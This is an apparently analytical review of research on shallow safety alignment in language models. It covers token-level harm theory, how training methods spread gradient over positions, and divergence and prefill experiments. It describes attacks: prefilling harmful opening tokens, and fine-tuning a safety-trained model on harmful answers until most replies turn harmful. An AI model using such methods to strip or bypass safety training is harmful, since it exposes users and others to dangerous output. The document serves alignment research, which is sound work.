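The first token accounts for almost three quarters of the variance in whether a reply is safe. The refusing branch accounts for twice as much of the rest as the complying branch, even though refusals rarely become unsafe, because the model takes that branch nineteen times as often. These shares show where the variation in the outcomes of this model's own replies arises, so a large share at a fork does not mean that a reply is at high risk of becoming unsafe there.

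These shares also change as the model does. If the refusing opening becomes 99.9% likely and nothing else changes, the total variance falls to about 0.011, and the opening accounts for only 7% of it. About 92% now comes from later choices in replies that open with a refusal. That figure depends heavily on the invented 1% of refusals that go wrong, but in general, as training fixes the opening, a growing share of the remaining harm comes from later choices.

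Young does not measure harm information in a real model. Measuring it would take many samples because expected harm has to be estimated separately at each prefix. With 100 continuations from each of 300 prefixes, a single reply would need 30,000 judged samples. According to Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team did something similar to label training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that checks a reply while the model is still writing it. The team generated several continuations from each prefix, took the proportion that were unsafe as the risk at that point, and had a language model verify the result. Ant Group avoided this method for its own classifier because of the computation it requires.

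### The gradient and the harm horizon

Young's main theorem connects expected harm with training. For any parameter *θ* of the model,

The effect of a small change in a parameter *θ* on expected harm is a sum over token positions: ∂(expected harm)/∂*θ* = Σ over positions of the average over prefixes of Cov( expected harm after the next token, ∂ log *P*(next token | prefix)/∂*θ* ). The average at each position weights each prefix by its probability.

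The covariance is taken over the possible next tokens at one fork. Its second argument is how much each token's log-probability changes with the parameter. If raising the parameter shifts probability toward tokens that lead to more harm, the covariance is positive, and training to reduce harm lowers the parameter. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, however strongly the parameter affects which token is chosen.

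The proof starts from the policy gradient, in which the harm of the whole reply multiplies the log-probability derivative of every token. Young replaces the harm with its starting expectation plus the shifts in that expectation at each position. Products of a shift at one position and a derivative at another average to zero, so only products from the same position remain. For the logit of the refusing opening in the example, the covariance is −0.042, which has the opposite sign from before because the theorem is about harm instead of safety. The average at each position is over prefixes that the model writes, so each position again has a total weight of one.

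If harm information is zero at every position after some position *k*, the first *k* tokens completely determine the harm of the reply. Young proves that the converse also holds and calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon. The zero-gradient theorem follows because expected harm beyond the horizon no longer depends on the next token, so every covariance there is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young uses this to explain shallow safety alignment. If the choice between refusing and complying decides whether a reply is harmful, training to reduce harm produces no gradient at positions after that choice.

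For cases without a sharp horizon, Young proves that a position's contribution to the gradient is at most √*I*(*t*) times a constant that reflects how sensitive the token probabilities are to the parameters. Young takes this as a smooth version of the theorem, in which little harm information means little gradient. But the limit shrinks more slowly than the harm information, so a position with 1% of the opening's harm information has a tenth of the opening's limit. A hundred such positions would together have as much harm information as the opening, but if their gradients all pointed the same way, their combined gradient could be up to ten times the opening's limit. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a large combined effect from the many positions of a long reply.

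The harm-information and prefix-probability explanations predict different results when a model makes its decision later in the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation, write a token that records its decision, and then answer. The KL divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions of the model is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. If a token's weight came from being early, the first few tokens should have changed most. The result fits Young's account better, although some of the divergence must come from learning the new format, which is unrelated to harm.

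### When harm comes late

A direct request for something dangerous invites a yes or no at the start of the reply, but many other requests do not. Suppose someone asks a long question about household chemicals. Nearly all of the question is harmless, but a full answer could include one dangerous detail far into the reply. The model declines to answer 5% of the time. When it does answer, it includes the detail with probability 0.1, after about 300 tokens.

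The opening now has harm information of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The later choice has 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0855, which is 99.4% of the total. Moving 0.04 of probability from answering to refusing raises the safety score by 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, and nine in ten of the answers it removes would have been safe. Moving 0.04 from including the detail to leaving it out raises the score by 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, more than nine times as much.

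This gain assumes that the model learns to leave out the detail regardless of the wording before it. In real answers the detail would appear at different positions, so the harm information would be spread over many late positions instead of concentrated at one.

Computer code provides real cases. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) observes that security flaws are often very localized, such as a call to an unsafe function when a safe one with nearly the same name exists, an encryption key that is too short, or a count that is off by one. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) builds a training method on the same observation. It uses about 10,000 pairs of Python programs written by GPT-4o, one insecure and one secure, which are nearly identical apart from the flaw. Preference methods similar to DPO usually compare all the tokens in both programs. The new method compares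 only the tokens that differ, and trains on the rest of the secure program by ordinary imitation. It reduced security issues by 19–40% on four benchmarks and improved code quality on two others. Without the imitation part, the models learned to write broken code in which the automatic checkers found no flaws.

These results show that a few tokens, often far from the start, can determine whether a program is safe. They do not quite show that its safety is determined late, because the models in this study also learned to write out the likely security problem before the code, which may partly determine the outcome in advance. Some flaws also have no single location. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) argues that vulnerabilities rarely come from one token and more often from missing logic or inadequate checks. A missing check becomes a flaw gradually, as the program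 continues past the places where the check could have gone.

According to the same paper, when the whole program receives a single reward, the few tokens that matter for security get only a tiny part of the training signal. By Young's theorem, the other tokens should contribute nothing on average because their covariance with harm is zero, but in a finite sample they add noise. A late decision can therefore have almost all of the harm information and still be hard to learn from whole-reply rewards, because the reply has so many other tokens.

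Late harm looks more common in some datasets than in others. *SingProbe Technical Report* finds that in existing safety datasets most unsafe replies turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can score well on them by reacting to the question or the first few words. Ant Group's team therefore built a test set of 2,428 replies, 210 of them checked by hand, that includes harmful answers placed after safe background text or after answers to harmless questions. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), another output classifier, also covers harm that follows a disclaimer, a refusal or a long innocent beginning. The concentration of harm near the start may partly reflect how people collected the prompts, since a blunt harmful request tends to produce a reply that is harmful from its first sentence.

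Harm can become likely well before the first harmful word appears. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies and compared its position with where classifiers intervened. Two classifiers trained on token-level labels, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to intervene before the marked token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to keywords. Some of these early interventions may be justified, though, because a classifier trained on the proportion of unsafe continuations should react when harm becomes probable.

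### Does standard training have to be shallow?

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality". The zero-gradient theorem supports this only if there is an exact horizon, a token position by which the safety of every reply is settled. Real models are unlikely to have one much before the end of the reply. Under a rule like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a reply that has become unsafe stays unsafe, but one that is safe so far can still turn harmful until it ends. Language models also give every token some positive probability, as Young notes in another context. If one reply in a thousand begins as a refusal and turns harmful at token 400, the horizon is at token 400 or later.

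Without an exact horizon, perfect optimization can greatly change late behavior. If λ is the constant that multiplies expected harm in Young's objective, the exact minimum gives each reply a probability equal to its base probability times exp(−λ × harm), rescaled so that the total is one. With the example model as the base model and λ = 3, harmful replies become about twenty times less probable relative to safe ones. The share of complying openings falls from 5% to 0.8%, and the chance of turning back after one rises from 10% to 69%.

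That chance would be 69% however rare complying openings were at first. When a fork is rarely visited, the safety gain from turning back more often and the KL penalty for the change shrink in the same proportion, so the best balance between them stays the same. But rarity also weakens the gradient toward this balance, so training may end long before the model's behavior at the fork has changed. In this example, a shallow result would therefore be a failure of optimization, not the best solution to the objective. At forks where harm is already certain, however, the exact minimum leaves the base probabilities unchanged, as Young says.

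Averaging over the model's own replies also hides late changes. At the exact minimum in the example, the average KL divergence is about 0.029 at the first position and 0.016 at the second, but it is 1.0 after a complying opening. Someone who measured it only on ordinary replies might conclude that the model had learned nothing about recovery. Harm information has the same limitation, since it gives almost no weight to forks that the model almost never reaches. If a user prefills a complying opening, the whole outcome depends on the next choice, which had 9% of the harm information without the prefill. Young's proposed remedy penalizes the model for failing to recover from harmful prefixes, and takes those prefixes from a separate source because the model rarely produces them itself.

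Measurements on trained models do not show an abrupt stop either. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B with its base model on harmful requests, over roughly the first twenty tokens of the reply. The divergence between the two models fell from about 1.8 at the early positions to about 0.5 at the later ones. The remaining divergence does not refute Young, who shows in an appendix that training can change late positions as a side effect, through shared parameters, without making them safer.

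*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured something closer to safety, namely how much less probable each token of 200 unsafe replies became after training. It compared ordinary training with a staged version. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less probable in the first case and about 8,000 times in the second. Even ordinary training therefore affected tokens well past the opening. However, making one harmful wording less probable does not ensure that the model will write something safe instead. The zero-gradient theorem also does not cover training on given texts, because it concerns the expected harm of replies that the model writes itself.

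Young acknowledges several limits. The theory assumes that harm is fixed and known, but developers train against a reward model, which can be wrong and may have its own harm horizon. Each prompt has its own profile of harm information, and Young offers no way to combine these into one measure of depth, so a model could be deeply aligned on the training prompts and shallowly aligned on new ones. Training applies no pressure where the gradient is zero, but the base model may already behave safely there. Harm also depends on meaning, while the theory is defined over tokens, and a model may commit early to a harmful answer and then express it in many ways. The theory also covers only a single reply. In a conversation, a model that has partly complied can still refuse in its next turn, so the harm horizon would have to extend over several exchanges.

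## Which positions supervised and reinforcement training actually change

The lemma gives the effect of a set of token-level changes on the safety score, but it doesn't predict which changes training will make. Training may never make a change that would greatly improve the score, because no training example would produce it, and much of training may go into changes that hardly affect the score. The changes training makes depend largely on where it gets its prefixes, so we need to know the source of the prefixes to explain why safety training is often shallow.

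### Prefixes from the model and prefixes from the data

In reinforcement learning, a prefix with a probability of 0.05 begins about 5% of the replies the model writes for training. Sampling therefore already accounts for the prefix probability, so multiplying by it would count it twice.

In the two-choice example, about 50 of 1,000 sampled replies open by complying, and about 5 of those turn back. If a safe reply earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, the simplest form of the method uses only those five replies to train the model to turn back. Each raises the logit of turning back by 0.9 times the step size. Averaged over all 1,000 replies, the increase is 0.0045 times the step size, as in the logit version of the lemma. If training made complying openings as rare as one in 1,000, only one reply in 10,000 would turn back, and about 90% of batches of 1,000 replies would contain no such reply. More than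 a third of batches would contain no complying opening at all, so they would give no direct signal about what to do after one.

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is

−Σ log *P*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens),

summed along the text, with the same coefficient at every position. At each position, training pushes up the logit of the given token by one minus its current probability, and pushes down every other logit by that token's probability. The probability of the prefix does not appear. If a training text turns back after a complying opening, the push towards turning back is 0.9, whether the model writes that opening once in twenty replies or once in a million.

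The table shows how much training changes the logit of the safer choice at each fork, per unit of step size. In the last row, the loss covers only turning back, and the complying opening is context.

| Training | At the opening | After a complying opening |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, averaged over sampled replies | 0.042 | 0.0045 |
| Supervised, on a reply that refuses at once | 0.05 | 0 |
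| Supervised, on turning back after a complying opening | 0 | 0.9 |

The lemma still determines how much these updates change the safety score. Per unit of step size, the supervised refusal adds about 0.0042 to the score, and the example of turning back adds about 0.0081. The model reaches the later fork in only 5% of its replies, but the example there adds almost twice as much because the model has much more to learn at that point. If the loss also covered the complying opening, training would make that opening more probable and lower the score by about 0.080, ten times the gain from turning back.

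In their theorem on supervised fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues apply the prefix weights only to prefixes of replies that the model writes during evaluation. The training prefixes are drawn independently from the training data and don't carry these weights. Their lemma therefore can't by itself explain why supervised training would concentrate on early tokens. Qi and colleagues attributed this to the data, since people seldom write refusals that begin with harmful text.

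That explanation fits DPO less well, because the rejected reply in a safety pair is usually a harmful answer, so the data does include harmful prefixes. DPO lowers the probability of the harmful tokens that follow them, but it has no example of a refusal after a harmful prefix. It also gives every token in a pair the same weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Learning to open safely can therefore weaken training on the later tokens. If the probability of the refusing opening rises from 10% to 99% and that of the complying one falls from 90% to 1%, the weight drops to 0.34 when DPO's strength parameter β is 0.1. When β is 0.5, it drops to 0.03, and training on the later tokens would almost stop.

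### Tokens that the base model already predicts

Lyu and colleagues argue that training is shallow because the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once the reply has begun as one. The model therefore learns little from the later tokens, and training mainly changes the tokens that start the refusal. This explanation does not use prefix probability.

The proof begins with the step from logits to probabilities. It assumes that, after some point in a training reply, the base model gives each next token a probability *p* above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to the logits is a matrix with *P*(*i*)(1 − *P*(*i*)) on the diagonal and −*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) elsewhere, where *P*(*i*) is the probability of token *i*. The sum of its squared entries is at most 1 − *p*², which is less than 2ε, so small changes to the logits barely change a nearly certain prediction.

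The parameters affect probabilities only through the logits. If the logits respond to the parameters by at most a constant *C*, the late probabilities respond by at most *C*√(2ε). Dividing by *p* turns this into a limit on the gradient of the log-probability:

contribution of one late token ≤ *C*√(2ε) / (1 − ε).

The same limit applies to each token of both replies in DPO. Theorem 2.1 covers training over many steps. Each update makes the late predictions slightly less certain, so ε grows with each step, but slowly while it is small. If the steps are small enough, the late probabilities end up within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. Lyu and colleagues assume that the opening becomes safe, and the theorem does not prove it.

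On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the measured late probabilities were around 0.5 instead of nearly 1. At *p* = 0.5, the limit on the sum of squared entries is 0.75, but that sum can't exceed 0.25 for any distribution, so the limit rules out nothing. The supervised push on the correct token's logit is 1 − *p*, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5. Late tokens therefore still get, on average, about half of the largest possible push, which is 1, and a refusal of 300 tokens has many more late tokens than early ones.

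Having many late tokens weakens the argument, even when the model predicts each one with near certainty. With ε = 0.01, the limit on each late token's contribution is about 0.14*C*, so 300 of them could contribute up to about 43*C*. Calculating the supervised gradient directly gives a limit one-tenth as large, but the total could still be as large as the contribution of a few opening tokens.

The condition on step size also limits how far the parameters can move over the whole of training. Suppose late tokens start 99% certain and the tolerance is 0.1. If the opening logits are no more sensitive to the parameters than later logits, the probability of a refusing opening can rise by at most about 0.16. Safety training often has to raise it much further. The theorem may describe the start of training, or a network whose opening logits are unusually sensitive, but under its stated conditions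 it probably does not cover a full run.

Much of the idea would still hold under the weaker assumption that the base model continues refusals in roughly the way the training data does. Suppose half of the training refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes its own word up by 0.5 and the other down by 0.5, so the pushes cancel on average. In general, the average supervised gradient at a prefix is the model's next-token distribution minus the data's, as Huang and colleagues write it. The late signal is therefore small when the two distributions are close, however uncertain each word may be.

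Measuring average probabilities does not test this, since it doesn't compare the two distributions. The cancellation also requires several continuations of the same prefix. Most late prefixes in a small dataset have only one, so a model that sees the dataset many times may memorize its wording. That would change late positions, but mostly by shifting probability between phrasings of the same refusal, which hardly affects safety.

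The most direct measurement of gradients by position comes from training a model to be less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused harmful requests, on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss at each token and the size of the gradient it produced were both much larger at the first few positions. The share of harmful replies to test requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The next-token distributions also changed most at the start of the reply.

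All the training prefixes in this experiment came from the data, so sampling frequency can't explain the pattern of gradients. The pattern looks much more like the one Lyu and colleagues describe, in which the model assigns a very low probability to a harmful opening but then predicts the rest of the answer fairly well. But the experiment does not show that safety training has an equally uneven gradient. A base model hasn't been trained to avoid refusing, so it probably assigns a higher probability to the start of a refusal than a safety-trained model assigns to a harmful opening.

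### Do gradients fade with position?

Bach and colleagues argue that training is shallow because the training signal weakens along the reply. In their account, a late token depends on a longer context, so its gradient is diluted as it passes through the model's attention computations. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while late tokens contribute only to their own terms. They consider both effects inherent in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

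The argument seems wrong for transformers, the type of network behind these models. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, so the gradient from token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the gradient from token 1, rather than through 199 earlier steps. A later token can attend to more positions, but that alone does not make its gradient smaller.

Gradient from later terms of the loss reaches the internal states at early positions. It trains those states to support later predictions and has no particular tendency to change the early predictions. The same weights compute every position, so no separate set of early parameters receives more training.

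The base models that Lyu and colleagues measured predicted late tokens better than early ones. This suggests that the signal does not decay in this way. Pretraining uses the same loss, so such decay should have made those models poor at predicting late tokens.

The size of the gradient from the loss term at each position could help settle which positions training changes. Bach and colleagues define this quantity, but their published paper reports no values for it. Their evidence is mainly a declining KL divergence and counts of what they call base-favored tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In the first few positions after a harmful request and an adversarial prefix, they counted about 45 of these tokens, compared with 30 for harmless requests. Beyond position 15, the counts were about 35 and 25.

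Bach and colleagues interpret tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the chat model as signs of unfinished learning. But the probabilities of all tokens add up to one in both models, so any change leaves some tokens more probable under the base model. The counts of these tokens are also highest at the start of the reply, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to "training contention" and the remaining late ones to weak gradients, so either result would have fitted their account. The most common of these tokens were the end-of-text token, brackets and line breaks, which may simply reflect training in a chat format. The comparison also used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

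Another intervention lowered the logits of base-favored tokens while the model wrote, in proportion to how far the base model's logits exceeded the trained model's. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token harmful prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points. The intervention widens the gap between the two models on these tokens, so they can't measure how much learning remains. By the same reasoning, the penalty in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), a preprint of the same work, is odd. It grows with the number of base-favored tokens, so it should be strongest near the start of a reply, where learning is supposedly most complete.

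The decoding result suggests that, after a harmful prefix, the difference between the two models already favours safe replies, and that amplifying this difference can prevent most harmful ones. If so, training had a useful but weak effect at those positions. However, the intervention also raised the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, so some replies may have counted as safe because the text had become incoherent.

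### Changes that spread through shared weights

The figures in the table ignore the kernel, which carries the effect of an update from one prefix to others. For a training prefix *u* and an evaluation prefix *h*, Huang and colleagues define it as the product of the derivatives of the two sets of logits with respect to the parameters. An entry is large when the same parameters strongly affect one token's logit at *u* and another's at *h*. The change in the logits at *h* is approximately

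Δ*z*(*h*) ≈ −η Σ *K*(*h*, *u*) *G*(*u*),

where η is the step size, *G*(*u*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at *u*, and the sum runs along the training text. Lemma 2.8 puts this change into the logit version of the safety formula. An update improves safety through *h* if it moves the logits there towards the tokens that safe replies use, with the same weights as before.

Training can therefore still change the model's predictions after a prefix that never appears in the training data. In the example, reinforcement learning raises the logit of the refusing opening by 0.042 and the logit of turning back by 0.0045. If the kernel carried a tenth of the increase at the opening over to the later fork, it would roughly double the increase there. This is plausible because refusals begin with many of the same words in both places. But the model may instead learn to refuse only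 at the very start of a reply, in which case the kernel would carry over almost nothing. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, and they limit the theory to supervised training on modest amounts of data.

Young is more pessimistic about shared weights. When all positions share parameters, the best small change to them depends on the sum of the gradients from every position. This change can alter the next-token distributions at positions beyond the harm horizon. Young calls these alterations incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with expected harm. He therefore predicts that a trained model will differ from its base model at late positions but will be no more likely to recover from a harmful prefix.

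The prediction does not follow from the proof. Beyond the horizon, expected harm is the same whatever the model writes, so it is uncorrelated with any other quantity. This result would hold even if training made the model apologize after every harmful answer. The result also averages over prefixes that the trained model writes itself, while the prediction concerns harmful prefixes from elsewhere, after which the harm of the whole reply may still be undecided. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether learning to refuse at the start also improves recovery.

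Some evidence suggests that training can make later text safer. *ShallowDefend* reports that overwriting the token in which the model records its decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, as expected if the decision controls what follows. It also reports that training both changed the decision and made the reply after it more robust. This result does not isolate the kernel, because the training may have acted on the later text directly.

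### What the fine-tuning experiments tested

Huang and colleagues ran their own experiments to test other parts of their theory. Since the supervised gradient is the model's distribution minus the data's, they split its effect on the safety score into a driving force from the training data and a rebound force from the model's current distribution. The rebound force tends to oppose the direction in which earlier training moved the model.

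Researchers gave base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B a short round of general instruction training, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 safe replies and finally on unsafe ones. The safety score quickly fell back to where it had started, however long the training on safe replies had lasted. Similarly, models trained to give harmful advice soon stopped giving it when they were trained on good advice.

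The theory predicts a stronger rebound when the model's safe replies are less varied. To test this, researchers paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of refusal: a single fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, replies written by another model, and those replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety scores. Those trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster. This was true even when the researchers compared models at equal safety scores, and also when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

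In a third stage, the researchers tested relearning by taking models whose safety scores had returned to within half a percentage point of the starting value and training them on the safe replies again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage improved faster. The models' probabilities also still showed the effect of the first stage, even though their safety scores had reversed. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was −1.376 before the first stage and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safe training and the later reversal, which makes a typical token about 40% more probable.

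None of these experiments measured the prefix weight. They varied the training data and the length of training. The log-probabilities were averaged over all positions, so they could not show where in the replies the traces remained. Huang and colleagues present the results as consistent with their theory and do not claim to have measured the forces in it. A test of the prefix weight would change token probabilities by the same amount at forks that have different known probabilities but similar gaps in future safety, then compare the effects on the safety score.

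### How to tell the explanations apart

Young proposes measuring, at each position after a harmful prefix, the KL divergence from the base model and the probability that the next token begins a recovery. If the divergence is well above zero but recovery is no more likely than in the base model, training has changed the late positions through shared weights without making them safer. If recovery is also more likely, the change through shared weights has helped, and a low prefix probability is less of an obstacle than it seems.

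This would not distinguish the account of Lyu and colleagues from that of Bach and colleagues, because late tokens in ordinary replies are usually also the predictable ones. To separate the two accounts, researchers could record each token's gradient in supervised training and compare early and late tokens to which the base model had given the same probability. Some of the replies would need a surprising word far from the start, such as an unexpected reason for refusing at token 100. That word's gradient should be about as large as that of an equally surprising opening if predictability is what matters, and clearly smaller if the signal decays with position.

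To test the role of sampling, researchers could run reinforcement learning twice from the same base model, once with replies that the model begins itself and once with some replies that start from harmful prefixes. They would then measure how well each trained model recovers from harmful prefixes that neither run used. If the second model recovered much better, that would mean the rarity of harmful prefixes had limited the first model's training. A supervised run on plain refusals would also be useful because its data contain no harmful prefixes, so any improvement in recovery would have to come through the shared weights.

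## Tests on trained models: where behaviour changed and what the opening words decide

Researchers have run two kinds of test on trained models. In one, they compare next-token probabilities at each position before and after training, which measures the token-level changes in the lemma. In the other, they prefill the opening words and count the harmful results. Prefilling gives the opening a prefix probability of one, so the count measures future safety without any weighting.

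### Where training changed the probabilities

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at every token of a set of harmful answers. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused wrote the answers, one for each of 330 harmful instructions. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. When the researchers trained the Llama chat model on harmful answers, its predictions also changed most at the first few tokens.

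The trained models' own replies were just as uniform at the start. Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" on 96.7% of the instructions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1%.

These two results describe the models after very different prefixes. The stock phrases come from the models' own replies, while the divergence at token 20 is measured after nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, which these models would hardly ever write. A low divergence there means that training barely changed the model's predictions once a harmful answer was under way. It doesn't show how much training changed the later parts of an ordinary refusal.

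KL divergence also counts every change in the probabilities, whether or not it affects safety. In the two-choice example, raising the probability of the refusing opening from 0.95 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.025 and increases the safety score by 0.0356. Suppose instead that the refusing opening has two equally safe phrasings, each with probability 0.475, and that training changes these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.01. The divergence is then 0.60, about 24 times as large, but the safety score does not change.

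Similarly, in the *ShallowDefend* experiment with a decision token, both the aligned and the unaligned versions of the model diverged sharply from the base model at the first position, because they begin by writing an assessment while the base model starts to answer immediately. Most of that early divergence must therefore come from the new format rather than from alignment, whose effect peaked later, near the decision.

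Divergence between models also peaks early when training is not mainly about safety. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 instructions from two general-purpose datasets to compare a Llama 3 model trained with DPO for general quality with the supervised model it started from. (This Qi is not the lead author of the 2024 paper.) The divergence was high for the first tokens of a reply and fell considerably as the reply went on. The start of a reply sets its tone, format and approach, so training for almost any purpose may change the start most.

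The pattern also appears without training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with a copy that had an instruction to refuse in its prompt. The model without the instruction replied to 500 harmful requests, and the researchers measured the divergence between the two copies along those replies. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and declined after about the thirtieth. It was also higher than position alone would explain at words that typically begin a compliant answer and at formatting marks, such as those for titles and bold type.

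The two copies had identical parameters, so uneven gradients cannot have caused this peak. It reflects where a model instructed to refuse would write something different from one that complies. The decline suggests that even an explicit instruction to refuse has less effect on the next word once a compliant reply is under way. Part of the decline, though, probably occurs because grammar and context leave little choice about most words in the middle of a text.

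Safety training does not always leave an early peak. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. A profile like this shows that training changed the late predictions, but only a test of finished replies can show whether those changes made the replies safer.

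A large early divergence therefore shows where training changed the model, but doesn't show where safety is decided. Lyu and colleagues would expect the same pattern wherever the base model could already predict the rest of the training replies. In the lemma, the divergence measures only the size of the changes, which still have to be multiplied by prefix probability and future safety.

### How early one can tell a better reply from a worse one

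Qi, Qiu and colleagues took datasets of paired replies, cut off the ends of both replies in each pair, and trained reward models on what was left. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy on the safety part of the benchmark.

| Training data | Full replies | First half | First quarter |
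|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| SHP (replies written by people) | 79.1% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

The first half of each reply was about as useful as the whole. The first quarter was nearly as useful for Skywork, but for RLHFlow, using only that quarter lost more than a third of the improvement over guessing. The SHP result matters because people wrote the replies in that dataset. Language models wrote the replies in the others, so the concentration of useful information near the start could have been specific to model-written text.

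These results concern a much longer stretch of text than the divergence profiles do. A quarter of a 300-token reply is 75 tokens, so a reward model trained on that quarter is trained on far more than a stock refusal. The results also come from pairs of replies that someone else wrote, whereas harm information, in Young's sense, measures how much each token settles about harm in one particular model's replies. In a dataset of contrasting pairs, the difference between the replies may become obvious much sooner.

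Training the language model itself on shortened pairs gave a less favorable result. Qi, Qiu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare its replies to general requests with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full replies and 25.2% after training on first halves. After training on first quarters it was 21.1%, so that training did not improve the general quality of the replies.

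One of their decoding experiments comes close to measuring a term of the exact formula. The DPO model generated the first *t* tokens of each reply and the supervised model generated the rest. This mixture differs from the supervised model only at the first *t* positions, so the gain in average reward is exactly the sum of those positions' contributions in the version of the formula that uses new prefix probabilities and old future values. At the same divergence from the supervised model, the mixture achieved a higher reward than blending the two models' probabilities at every position, so the early changes added more reward per unit of divergence. The reward measured general quality rather than safety.

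### Fixing a refusing or a harmful opening

To test how the opening words affect the rest of a reply, Qi and colleagues (2024) began the replies of the two base models with words of refusal. These models had no safety training, so what followed came from what they had learned about ordinary text. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
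| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

For untrained Llama, the chance of a safe reply was 0.314 when the model chose its own opening and 0.979 when the reply began with the longest refusal, a difference of 0.665. By the lemma, shifting probability from the model's usual openings to that refusal raises the chance of a safe reply by 0.665 times the amount shifted. A shift of 0.04 would therefore raise it by about 0.027.

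These figures give a rough estimate of how much a change in the opening alone could improve safety. Suppose training made untrained Llama open with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, as the chat model does, and changed nothing else. If the remaining replies stayed as harmful as before, between 16% and 18% of all replies would be harmful. That is about three quarters of the reduction from 68.6% to the chat model's measured rate of zero. With the longest refusal as the opening, about 5% would be harmful, which is 93% of the reduction. The rest of the improvement has to come from what the model writes after its first two or three words, or from safer replies when it does not open with a stock phrase.

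The difference between "I apologize" and "I apologize, but I cannot" also shows that it takes more than one token to determine whether the model refuses. After an apology, the untrained model still had a real chance of either refusing or answering. Some of the safe replies may also have been safe only because a base model went off topic, since a reply can be judged harmless without being a proper refusal.

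In the opposite test, Qi and colleagues started the trained models' replies with the first tokens of the harmful answers from their divergence analysis. The share of harmful results rose quickly with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to more than half. This is consistent with the divergence analysis, which used the same answers as prefixes. Training had changed the models' predictions very little after several harmful tokens, and after those same tokens the models often continued the harmful answer. An ordinary safety score would barely reflect this weakness, because the models rarely write such openings themselves.

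An opening can have such an effect without expressing refusal or consent. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a test on an Olmo base model, from the Allen Institute for AI, with two fixed openings that contained the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing. The model gave harmful replies to 42.4% of unsafe requests after one and 0.2% after the other. Both openings shifted the model's internal state toward that of written-out reasoning, so this shift alone cannot explain the difference. Future safety depends on the exact sequence of tokens and can differ greatly between two prefixes that look the same to a reader.

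### One fixed token in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their first words look much less informative. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The vast majority of replies began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", including replies that went on to refuse, so the first token these models normally choose reveals little about whether the reply will be safe.

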